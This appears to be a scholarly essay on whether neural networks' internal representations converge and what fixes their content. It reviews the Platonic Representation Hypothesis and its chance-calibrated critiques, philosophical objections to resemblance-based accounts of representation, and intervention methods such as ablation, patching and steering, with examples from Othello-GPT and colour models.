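Most of these studies compare a network with something outside it, but one can also compare two networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Alluding to Plato's cave, the paper likens an image and its caption to two shadows of the same event, and argues that models trained on either kind of shadow learn about the events behind them.

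"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models processing 1,024 images from Wikipedia with language models processing the captions. Each pair of models was scored by the highest neighbour overlap, with k = 10, between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

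The scores were low, with a maximum overlap between vision and language models of about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. For two unrelated representations at fixed layers, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of items. Here that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance but still far from full agreement, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether it shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. They also report trying CKA first and finding only a very weak trend.

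They offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Certain models learn by judging whether two observations a and b occurred close together or come from unrelated moments. In an idealised world, the best such model gives them vectors f(a) and f(b) with

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. If two colours each make up 10% of the pixels in a set of images, they would form 1% of neighbouring pairs by chance. If they form 2% instead, the logarithm is log 2, or about 0.69. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share an image or a caption, then the probabilities for images, captions and events are all the same, and so are the dot products the models learn.

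Huh and colleagues tested this idea on colours. They counted how often colours occur close together in small photographs, arranged the colours so that those often found together were near each other, and obtained roughly the layout of CIELAB. Language models gave a similar layout for colour words.

The assumption about events is very strong. If two species of mushroom look identical in photographs but have different names in the captions, the image doesn't determine the event and the proof no longer applies. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information images and text share may limit how closely their representations can align. In line with this, longer and more detailed captions increased alignment.

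### Correcting the scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can score higher without resembling each other more. CKA between two unrelated representations is above zero and grows with the number of units relative to the number of items. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score even if every match is accidental.

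Their correction shuffles the captions so that each image has a random partner, and then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they set a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. If s is the original score and its maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model has 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and about 0.09, so the order reverses.

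Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with as many images as the original study used. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Models agreed increasingly on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are, even at short distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since full agreement about distances would imply agreement about neighbours.

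The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the tests by strength in a lattice, a kind of partial order. Two representations with the same distances must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on all neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. The Platonic hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence is neighbour overlap, one of the weaker kinds.

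For neighbour overlap, the score expected by chance is the same for every pair of layers. For CKA, it grows with the number of dimensions in which a layer's activations vary substantially, and the threshold for the best pair of layers follows the highest of these chance scores. If that threshold rises faster than the score as models get larger, calibration removes the trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

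| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence on the full geometry remains an open question. The evidence for it is not strong, partly because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The trends also depended on how the activations were prepared. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, a simpler normalisation that didn't cut off extreme values reversed the trend for CKA and even for neighbour overlap, where it fell from 0.84 to −0.92.

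Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, found that it fell sharply on much larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues likewise found that, with k = 10 nearest neighbours, the median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the score expected by chance fell even faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. In a larger set, an image's ten nearest neighbours are also much closer to it, which makes the test more demanding. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, the scores stayed nearly stable.

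Shi and colleagues tested 136 pairs of vision and language models and found that allowing the models to stretch distances differently, while keeping the distances in the same order, explained almost none of the remaining disagreement between them.

### What agreement between networks can show

A task may not determine the distances between a network's activations. If one unit's activations double and the later weights on that unit halve, the outputs stay the same but the distances change. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs, and compared 48 pairs of separately trained networks for each amount of data. Without a penalty on large weights, no pair agreed on distances, neighbours or CKA within the limits set in advance, however much data the networks had. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once the networks had at least 4,096 training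 examples. Two networks can therefore do a task equally well but differ in their geometry, and some of the geometry they share may come from the training method rather than the world.

Philosophers have also questioned what the networks are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the "statistical model of reality" that Huh and colleagues describe is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This seems mostly a problem of wording, because Huh and colleagues also speak of a representation *of* the probabilities of events, which networks could share.

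Landau and Keren raise a more serious objection, that apparent convergence may partly reflect random or spurious correlations and that the hypothesis has no criterion for what fixes the content of a representation. The calibrated results are evidence against pure chance, since shuffled captions produce less neighbour overlap. But two networks could still agree because both rely on the same shortcut. For example, two mushroom classifiers trained on the same 1,000 photographs could have a neighbour overlap of 1 because both arrange mushrooms by cap colour, and this wouldn't settle whether their features represent red caps or poison.

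## Why resemblance alone does not fix what is represented

Two networks can agree perfectly without settling what either of them represents. Philosophers have given several arguments that a perfect match with the world wouldn't settle it either, some of which began as arguments about pictures or physics. Structuralists, who base representation on structural resemblance, can answer some of these arguments, though usually by adding something to resemblance.

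### Goodman on direction

Nelson Goodman began *Languages of Art* (1968) by attacking the idea that a picture represents whatever it resembles. He had two premises:

1. Everything resembles itself, and if one thing resembles another, the other resembles it equally.
2. Few things represent themselves, and a portrait represents its sitter although the sitter doesn't represent the portrait.

A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), any account of scientific representation has to explain this difference in direction. Resemblance goes both ways, so representation can't be the same thing as resemblance.

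Structural resemblance has the same problem. If a one-to-one map from activations to towns preserves a relation, the reverse map does too, so the feature and the road resemble each other equally. Every structure also resembles itself, because one can match each item with itself.

Some of the symmetry disappears under a weaker definition, which the philosopher Marco Facchin adapts from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie in *Neural Representations Unobserved*. It requires the outside relation to hold whenever the internal one does, but not the other way round. Suppose the internal relation is "higher by more than 0.2" and the outside relation is "further along the road". Whenever one of the four activations is higher than another by more than 0.2, its town is further along. But C is further along than B, and its activation is only 0.1 higher, so this resemblance runs only from the feature to the road.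 Choosing "higher" as the internal relation easily restores the symmetry, though, and every structure still resembles itself.

Goodman's argument refutes only the view that representation is just resemblance. A relation that isn't symmetrical can still consist partly in one that is. Being someone's brother, for example, consists partly in being siblings, although a man's sister isn't his brother. Most structuralists likewise treat resemblance as one part of representation. They then have to explain why the activations represent the towns and not the reverse. In *Objective similarity and mental representation* (2013), Alistair Isaac does this by counting only mappings that a causal process produces. The names of the towns cause the activations, which don't in turn cause the towns.

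### Newman and Putnam on freely chosen relations

Bertrand Russell had argued in the 1920s that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. His argument also applies to structural resemblance:

1. Any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation.
2. If two collections have the same number of members, one can match the members one to one and copy any set of ordered pairs from one collection to the other.
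3. So if someone says only that a collection has *some* relation with a certain structure, we learn nothing about it except how many members it has (or that it has enough of them).

Four towns form 16 ordered pairs, including the pairs of each town with itself. A relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among the towns. Each has a counterpart among the four activations, which were 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.9 for D. Suppose the only buses run from A to C, from C to B and from D to A. The counterpart relation holds only from 0.1 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.9 to 0.1. It matches the bus routes exactly, although nobody would think of it without the timetable.

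The matching is also arbitrary. If we pair 0.1 with D instead of A, and shuffle the others however we like, all 65,536 relations still have counterparts. The 18 colour terms that Abdou and colleagues studied have 2³²⁴ relations, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷.

Hilary Putnam later applied a similar idea to language. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. The sentence is still true, because some cherries are on trees. He shows how to change what words refer to throughout a language while every sentence keeps its truth value. In the towns example, we could swap what "B" and "C" refer to. If we also reinterpret "further along" to match, "C is further along than B" remains true. So the truth values of sentences don't determine what their words refer to.

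The measurements in real networks are still not trivial, because researchers who use representational similarity analysis choose the relation (usually a distance) before they see the result, and the match can then fail. For the four towns, no other assignment of the activations gave a correlation as high as 0.95. But a theory of content has to explain why distance between activations counts and the relation copied from the bus timetable doesn't.

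O'Brien and Opie reply that only physical relations among the vehicles count. But an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, repeated by Williams, shows that this admits too much. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in colour and that their hues happen to match some relation among things in the environment. The differences in hue are physical, but nothing in the brain responds to them, so they probably don't represent anything. Artificial networks also have relations that don't affect their outputs. For example, the units of a layer have an order in the computer's memory, but swapping two units together with all their weights leaves every output the same.

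Shea therefore requires the system's processing to respond to the internal relation. *Neural Representations Unobserved* similarly sets aside "unnatural" mappings because brains probably don't respond to them. This requirement seems to answer Newman well, but it adds a causal fact about the system to the resemblance. It also restricts only the relations inside the network.

### Rival targets

The intervals between the years 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1940 are proportional to the distances between the towns, with one year for every ten kilometres. The four activations therefore match the years and the towns equally well. For both, the correlation is 0.95, centred kernel alignment is about 0.98, and the nearest neighbours are the same. If what a feature represents depends only on how well its activations match a structure, this feature represents both the towns and the years, or neither.

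Here the relations, distance and duration, are both natural, and the later layers may well respond to differences between the activations. Williams gives a more extreme case, in which distances in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activations, the asteroids are irrelevant to how well the frog behaves.

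Structuralists can ask for a richer structure. If a fifth town lies on a side road, the towns form a two-dimensional pattern, which no set of years can match. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes used 39,585 places, and an unrelated set of things is extremely unlikely to have the same layout.

But some rivals match for a systematic reason. Local solar time changes by one hour for every 15° of longitude, so a feature that matches the longitudes of places matches their solar times equally well. Adding more places can't separate the two, because the same relation holds for every place. Isaac's restriction to causal mappings excludes the asteroids, and it excludes the years if only town names cause the activations. But it doesn't obviously rule out either longitude or solar time, because the same place names produce both matches. In a language model, it also doesn't settle whether the feature represents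 a town or the town's name, since the town affects the model only through text.

### Exact matches and errors

The activations fit the real road only roughly, but they fit a slightly different road perfectly. At 500 km per unit of activation, the differences between 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 put the towns at 0, 150, 200 and 400 km. On the real road, B is at 100 km, not 150 km. But if a feature represents whatever it resembles most closely, this one represents the other road without error, and we can't say that it puts B 50 km too far along.

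The rule that a feature represents its strongest correlate also leaves no room for inaccurate representation. This is a serious problem for a theory of representation, because an inaccurate representation of something should still represent it. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, is inaccurate but is still a model of the atom.

Robert Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), separates content from target. He accepts that a structure represents everything with the same structure, including things nobody has thought of. Its target depends on how the system uses it on a given occasion, and an error is a mismatch between content and target. So if the network uses the feature to deal with the real road, B is in the wrong place. This explains the error, but resemblance doesn't explain why the real road is the target.

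Another option is to accept looser matches. Andreas Bartels defended a structural account based on homomorphisms, which are relation-preserving maps that can send several items to one. He argued that a suitably weakened version can accommodate misrepresentation, but *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism* denies this. A looser standard lets the feature resemble the real road despite the error at B. However, the feature then also resembles many other roads, and the standard doesn't determine which of them the feature misrepresents.

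### Symmetry

Even if we know that a set of states represents colours, resemblance may not determine which state represents which colour. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a circle in that order, and four activation patterns v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ form the corners of a square. There are 24 ways to match the hues with the patterns, and eight of them preserve all the distances. These are the hues that go with v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, in that order:

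| Turn of the circle | Same direction | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | red, yellow, green, blue | red, blue, green, yellow |
| 90° | yellow, green, blue, red | yellow, red, blue, green |
| 180° | green, blue, red, yellow | green, yellow, red, blue |
| 270° | blue, red, yellow, green | blue, green, yellow, red |

Each pattern is matched with each hue in two of the eight pairings. If content depends only on preserved distances, v₁ represents red no more than it represents green, so it is not an error when v₁ occurs in response to a green object.

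The same applies to the circle of months that researchers have found in language models. An exact circle of 12 evenly spaced points can be matched with the months in 24 ways that preserve distances. The circular shape therefore rules out nearly all of the 479,001,600 possible matchings. But any point could still stand for any month, because two of the remaining 24 matchings pair that point with that month.

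Requiring richer structure works well here because colours also differ in lightness. Typical bright samples run from yellow, the lightest, through green and red to blue. Only one of the eight matchings preserves both this order and the distances around the circle. Real colour spaces are irregular in other ways, so exact symmetry is probably rare. But a theory that relies on this reply still implies that a system with perfectly symmetrical states couldn't have one state for red and another for green, which is odd if one of them is active only when something is red.

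Researchers avoid this problem when they measure resemblance because they pair each activation with the input that produced it. For example, they compare red with the pattern that occurred when they entered the word "red". This method is sensible, but it uses correlation to pair activations with inputs and resemblance only to compare distances. A theory that combines the two can distinguish v₁ from v₃, but it must also explain why the pairing is with the colour red rather than the word "red", which is the distance problem again.

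### Nested structure

Williams raises a different difficulty about colours. Language models process text, and the statistics of colour words resemble the colours. A model might rely only on its match with the word statistics, in which case its states would also match the colours, but only as a by-product. The argument depends on exact resemblance carrying over, so that states that resemble the word statistics also resemble the colours.

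Approximate resemblance carries over only if it is strong enough. Suppose we list the distance between every pair of colours three times, once in the model's activations, once in the word statistics and once in colour space. If the first list has a Pearson correlation of r with the second, and the second has a correlation of s with the third, then the correlation between the first and the third is at least

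rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r and s both 0.9, the minimum is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A correlation of 0.62 between the activations and the colours would then be no evidence that the model had captured anything about colour beyond the word statistics. With r and s both 0.7, the minimum is −0.02, so the activations need not resemble the colours at all. The argument is therefore strongest when the word statistics closely match the world.

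The argument doesn't show that the model represents word statistics instead of colours. A text-only model could work out facts about the world to predict the next word, and Williams treats whether it does as an open empirical question. Answering it requires cases where the structure of the word statistics differs from the structure of the world. Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. Richer structure helps less here than it did with the hues, because text may reflect the extra structure too.

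Many structuralists accept that use has to settle such cases. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, for instance, require that a system's success depend causally on how closely the vehicle resembles its target. If a poorer match to the colours would make the model worse at predicting text, but a poorer match to the word statistics would not, that would be evidence that the vehicle represents the colours.

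### Whether anyone has observed a structural representation

Facchin argues that real systems may not contain any structural representations. He starts from Gładziejewski's widely used analysis, in which a vehicle must meet four conditions to be a structural representation. It must structurally resemble its target. This resemblance must guide how the system acts toward the target, and must be able to do so even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, as someone in Buenos Aires can use a map of Tokyo to plan a trip. The system must also be able to detect errors in the representation.

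In neuroscience, many supporters of this analysis want representations to be physical parts of a mechanism. If they are, researchers should be able to observe them like any other part, but Facchin argues that nobody has.

Facchin first considers the responses of single neurons, but these have no obvious parts that could match the parts of a target. He then considers maps in the brain. The area that processes touch is laid out roughly like the body, but Facchin denies that the positions of its neurons matter to what they do. He cites an experiment in which researchers connected infrared sensors to this area in rats. All the rats learned to use the sensors whether or not the connections followed the layout of the body, but they learned faster when the connections did. Facchin notes that the researchers also changed which sensors fed which neurons, so they didn't test the layout alone. He also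 points out that most neurons respond to several things, which conflicts with the requirement of a one-to-one mapping. Polysemantic neurons in artificial networks raise the same problem.

Facchin's third candidate is an activation space, which is where researchers usually find resemblances in artificial networks. All the dots on a paper map exist at once, but a group of neurons can be in only one state at a time, so its possible states never exist together as parts of one thing. Shea defines a structural representation as a *collection* of representations, which would avoid the objection. Facchin replies that a collection of possible states is an abstract object and can't be part of a mechanism. His opponents must therefore give up either the claim that brains work by representations or the claim that explanations of the mind describe physical mechanisms.

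This objection is weaker for language models than for brains. A transformer computes a separate activation pattern for every token, so when a prompt lists four towns, patterns for all four exist together in the same layer, and later layers can combine information from them. But in most studies of resemblance, researchers record the pattern for one item at a time and compare the patterns afterwards, which doesn't show that the network ever compares them.

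Facchin also allows that a whole activation space's resemblance to a target might determine what its individual states represent, even if the space itself isn't a representation. Each state would get its content from its place in the overall match. Interpretability researchers assume something close to this when they decode a position or a date from a layer's activations. But the proposal isn't yet a theory of content, and like any such theory, it would have to deal with rival targets and symmetries.

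### Why agreement between networks doesn't settle content

Suppose two networks both have a feature with the activations 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 for the four towns. Anything that resembles one feature resembles the other equally well, so the years 1900 to 1940 are an equally good rival candidate for what each feature represents. The features also resemble each other perfectly, so if resemblance were enough for representation, each would represent the other. People who think networks are converging on reality presumably don't mean that.

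Landau and Keren raise a more general objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Alignment scores also can't distinguish accurate states from inaccurate ones. If poor lighting makes two networks respond to a horse as they do to dogs, their states agree, but both may be wrong.

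Their case is weaker where they say Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models have more spurious correlations between activations and properties in the world, because that study compared models with each other.

Landau and Keren think researchers would have to identify the vehicles, trace their causal role in the network and explain how they contribute to success and failure at tasks to support a stronger claim about content. They also question whether it makes sense to ask about content apart from any task. Two networks could arrange the 1,000 mushrooms identically while one controls a robot that collects red mushrooms for a display and the other controls a robot that removes poisonous ones from a kitchen. If content depends on the task, the same arrangement could represent colour in the first network and poison in the second.

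## How the rest of the network uses a feature

The two robots differ in what happens after their networks have arranged the mushrooms, and many philosophers think that this later processing helps to determine content. They use the term *consumer* for the part of a system that takes a vehicle as input and acts on it. On this view, what a vehicle represents depends on what its consumer does with it as well as on what produces it.

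In the mushroom classifier, u's consumer is the later step that outputs "poisonous" when u is 1. That output is right if the mushroom is poisonous, whatever its colour. This seems to support the reading that u represents poison, although u correlates more strongly with red caps. But the same arithmetic also fits the reading that u represents red caps and the consumer applies the rule "red mushrooms are poisonous".

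### Information, usability and use

Researchers mean several things by the claim that a system can use a state. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the concepts of representation in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels:

| Level | What makes a state a representation of X | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It carries information about X | Measuring a correlation |
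| 2. Usable | Its information about X matters to the system's goals and is in a format that later parts could read | Linear probes, representational similarity analysis |
| 3. Used | It affects what the system does | Intervention |

A rat looking for food in a maze may have a state that carries easily readable information about the texture of the walls. That information is useless for finding the food, but it becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out. By contrast, the retina's signals contain useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to read.

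Level 1 has the disjunction problem. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it represents *face or face-like object*, so it is never wrong. At Level 2, a researcher can assume that the area's task is to recognise other people, which makes its response to a socket an error. But Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about what the task is.

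At Level 3, researchers start from an actual mistake, such as a hand closing where there is no object, and look for the state that had the same effect it would have had if an object had been there. But the fault may not lie in that state. Someone who puts on prism glasses at first reaches to the side of objects, although the visual system still contains good information about where the objects are. Baker and colleagues call this misuse and suggest counting it as another kind of misrepresentation. If u represents red caps, the classifier's mistakes about red edible mushrooms are also misuse.

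Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. Level 3 has the strictest causal requirement, but even there a feature's causal role may not settle what it represents. For example, researchers have known for decades which brain region controls a frog's snap at prey, but they still disagree about what that region represents.

The levels also matter when researchers compare networks. Representational similarity analysis compares the geometry of two networks without testing whether either one uses it. In neural stitching, a Level 3 method, researchers feed the activations of one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use the first network's activations.

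### Deleting, patching and steering

The simplest intervention on a feature is deletion (or ablation), which fixes its activation at a constant such as 0. If we fix u at 0, the classifier outputs "edible" for all 1,000 photographs. Since 500 of the mushrooms are poisonous, its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. This shows that the network uses u, but not whether u represents red caps or poison, because accuracy would fall to 50% whether we had removed the colour information the network relied on or its verdict on poison.

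Deletion can also miss a feature that the network uses. Suppose a second unit always has the same activation as u, and the network outputs "poisonous" if either unit is 1. Fixing u at 0 now leaves the accuracy at 90%. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Unlike the fire, the network can be rerun, so researchers can delete each unit separately and then both together. The accuracy falls to 50% only when both are deleted.

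Deleting a direction is harder than deleting a unit. Take a layer with two units whose activations on some input are (4, 2). The strength along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has a strength of 0 along that direction. But the subtraction also lowers the first unit's activation from 4 to 1.6, which changes any other property that a later layer reads from that unit.

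A common method, iterative null space projection, repeats this step. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, delete the directions it uses, train a new probe on what is left, and continue until linear probes fail. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards, so a non-linear consumer might too. The method may also delete information about other properties, as in the example with two units. If it does, a drop in performance is hard to attribute to the property the researchers meant to delete.

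Patching replaces an activation with the one the same network produced for a different input. Suppose we copy u from a red edible mushroom to a white edible one. The output for the white mushroom changes from "edible" to "poisonous". If we instead copy u from a red poisonous mushroom to a red edible one, nothing changes, because u is 1 for both. These results don't show that u represents colour rather than poison. If u represents poison, it already misrepresented the red edible mushroom as poisonous, so the second patch replaced one state with another that had the same content. Harding makes the general point that patching tests a property only if we already assume that the network represented the source input correctly.

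Steering adds a vector to the activations or holds a feature at a chosen strength. Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal level. Claude 3 Sonnet's outputs then mentioned the bridge where they otherwise wouldn't have, and even described the model as the bridge. Raising a feature for brain science changed the model's answer about the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience. The first result is some evidence that the feature represents *Golden Gate Bridge* rather than *famous landmark*, since the outputs were about this bridge and not landmarks in general. However, the rest of the network never received the feature at ten times its normal level during training. Harding warns that activations far from their usual values can cause strange behaviour, which may get worse with every later layer.

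### Harding's three criteria

Harding combines probes and interventions. She proposes that a layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information for its task, and if they could misrepresent the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

To turn them into tests, we write h for the layer's activations on one input and g(h) for the probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of the property. An intervention a changes h into a(h).

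- **Information:** some probe predicts the property with an average loss below a chosen threshold.
- **Use:** the network's output gets worse after an intervention that makes the probe less certain, so that H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), where H is the entropy.
- **Misrepresentation:** the output gets better after an intervention that moves the probe's prediction closer to the true answer p, so that D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and positive for different ones.

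Both interventions must also meet a control condition, which requires them to leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly as they were.

In Harding's example, the language model BERT might wrongly classify the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. The explanation would pass the test if BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

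These tests use probes in place of the later layers, because nobody knows in advance how those layers read a property. An intervention has to work on every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. Harding considers it an open problem which probes are plausible, and recommends training several in practice.

The tests give some surprising results for u. A probe for poison has the same uncertainty, about 0.47 bits, whether u is 1 or 0. Fixing u at 0 therefore doesn't count as an ablation in Harding's sense, because it changes the probe's answer without increasing its uncertainty. Setting u to 0.5 does count, because a standard linear probe would then assign poison a probability of 0.5, which is a full bit of uncertainty. If the network also outputs each answer with a probability of 0.5, its chance of being right falls from 1 to 0.5 on 900 photographs but rises from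 0 to 0.5 on the other 100. Harding defines use separately for each input, so the network would then count as using the information on the 900 photographs but not on the 100. This seems odd, because the processing is the same for both groups.

The control condition is the more serious obstacle. Every change to u that affects the probe for poison also affects the probe for red caps, so we can't delete the information about only one of them. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data, there may be no fact of the matter about which one the activations represent.

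If we drop the control condition, we can apply the test for misrepresentation to a red edible mushroom. Changing u from 1 to 0 moves the probe for poison closer to the truth and improves the output from "poisonous" to "edible". By this test, u misrepresented whether the mushroom is poisonous. But the same change moves the probe for colour away from the truth, so u did not misrepresent the mushroom's colour. We can use the test to check whether u would be wrong about a given property, but we have to choose the property first.

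### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R of a system to represent z, where z can be a property, an object or almost anything else:

- **Information:** the mutual information between R and z is above zero.
- **Exploitability:** the system can make its z-related behaviour depend on R in a way that fits the supposed content.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust z-related behaviour, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances.
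- **Role:** R is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Someone can exploit the information a map of Toronto carries about the streets if they can navigate with it, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because it plays no part in any ink-related behaviour of its owner. Yetman uses this last condition to avoid concluding that everything represents whatever it correlates with.

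These conditions are close to Harding's, but hers apply to one task at a time. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how they make one trip. He also leaves out the possibility of misrepresentation, because he doubts that accurate representations always explain success and inaccurate ones always explain failure.

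The classifier meets the first condition for both red caps and poison, but the third condition may separate them. In a region where most red mushrooms are edible, the classifier still outputs "poisonous" for every red cap, so its colour-related behaviour is robust, but it no longer sorts mushrooms well by poison. This favours red caps as what u represents. However, Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the range of environments we want to explain. If that range includes only places where red mushrooms are usually poisonous, the poison-related behaviour is robust too. The conditions would then imply that u represents both properties, and that its activation on a red edible mushroom is accurate about colour and inaccurate about poison. Yetman doesn't claim to have a theory of how language models' representations get their content. His conditions are more useful for showing that a state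 represents something than for choosing between correlated candidates.

### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses its representations involves Othello-GPT, which learned the board game from lists of moves. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that up to 99.99% of its moves were legal. To check whether it had just memorised games, they trained it again without a quarter of the game tree (all the ways a game can unfold). In ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were then legal, though it could not have seen many of those games in training. Yetman concludes that the network wasn't retrieving stored sequences, but adds that behaviour alone can't show that a system has a representation. For example, a driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map, or may just have taken every right turn.

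Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the activations, but only non-linear probes succeeded. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe succeeded when they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

A small example shows how relabelling can make this difference. Suppose a network stores two numbers for an occupied square. The first, m, is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, p, is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A linear probe can read "mine" directly from m. A linear probe for "black" would need weights a and b and a constant c for which am + bp + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and p are both 1 or both −1,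 so

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these gives c > 0. A disc is white when one of the numbers is 1 and the other −1, so

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding these gives c < 0, which is a contradiction, so no linear probe can find the colour, even though m and p together determine it.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the feature. At each layer, they added a vector to the residual stream to flip one square from "yours" to "mine" or back, and compared the network's predicted moves before and after. The new predictions fitted the altered board. This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because the later layers responded as they should if the board itself had changed.

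It also gives a reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" to "black" and "white". A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so a consumer that predicts legal moves needs information about which discs belong to the player making the move. The network doesn't always depend on its representation of the board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often computes its next move before it has computed the board. This is probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then.

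### Using relations between activations

An ordinary deletion can't test Shea's requirement that a network respond to the relations between a feature's activations. Suppose two networks estimate distances from town A using the feature whose activations for towns A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. One stores an answer for each activation (0 km for 0.1, 100 km for 0.4, and so on) and uses the nearest entry. The other subtracts A's activation from the other town's and multiplies the result by 500. Deleting the feature would ruin both networks' estimates, even though only the second network responds to the relations between activations.

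A better test is to add 0.1 to all four activations. The differences between them stay the same, so the second network's answers don't change. But B's activation is now 0.5, so the first network uses C's stored answer and puts B 200 km from A instead of 100. Only the second network uses the resemblance between the activations and the road. The first responds to each activation separately, so we could assign the activations to the towns in any order as long as we changed the stored answers to match.

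Yetman describes a behavioural version of this test. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired the numerical codes of colours with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. Its answers therefore seem to have depended on relations between colours rather than memorised pairs. But Patel and Pavlick changed the prompts rather than the activations, so this isn't direct evidence about any internal geometry.

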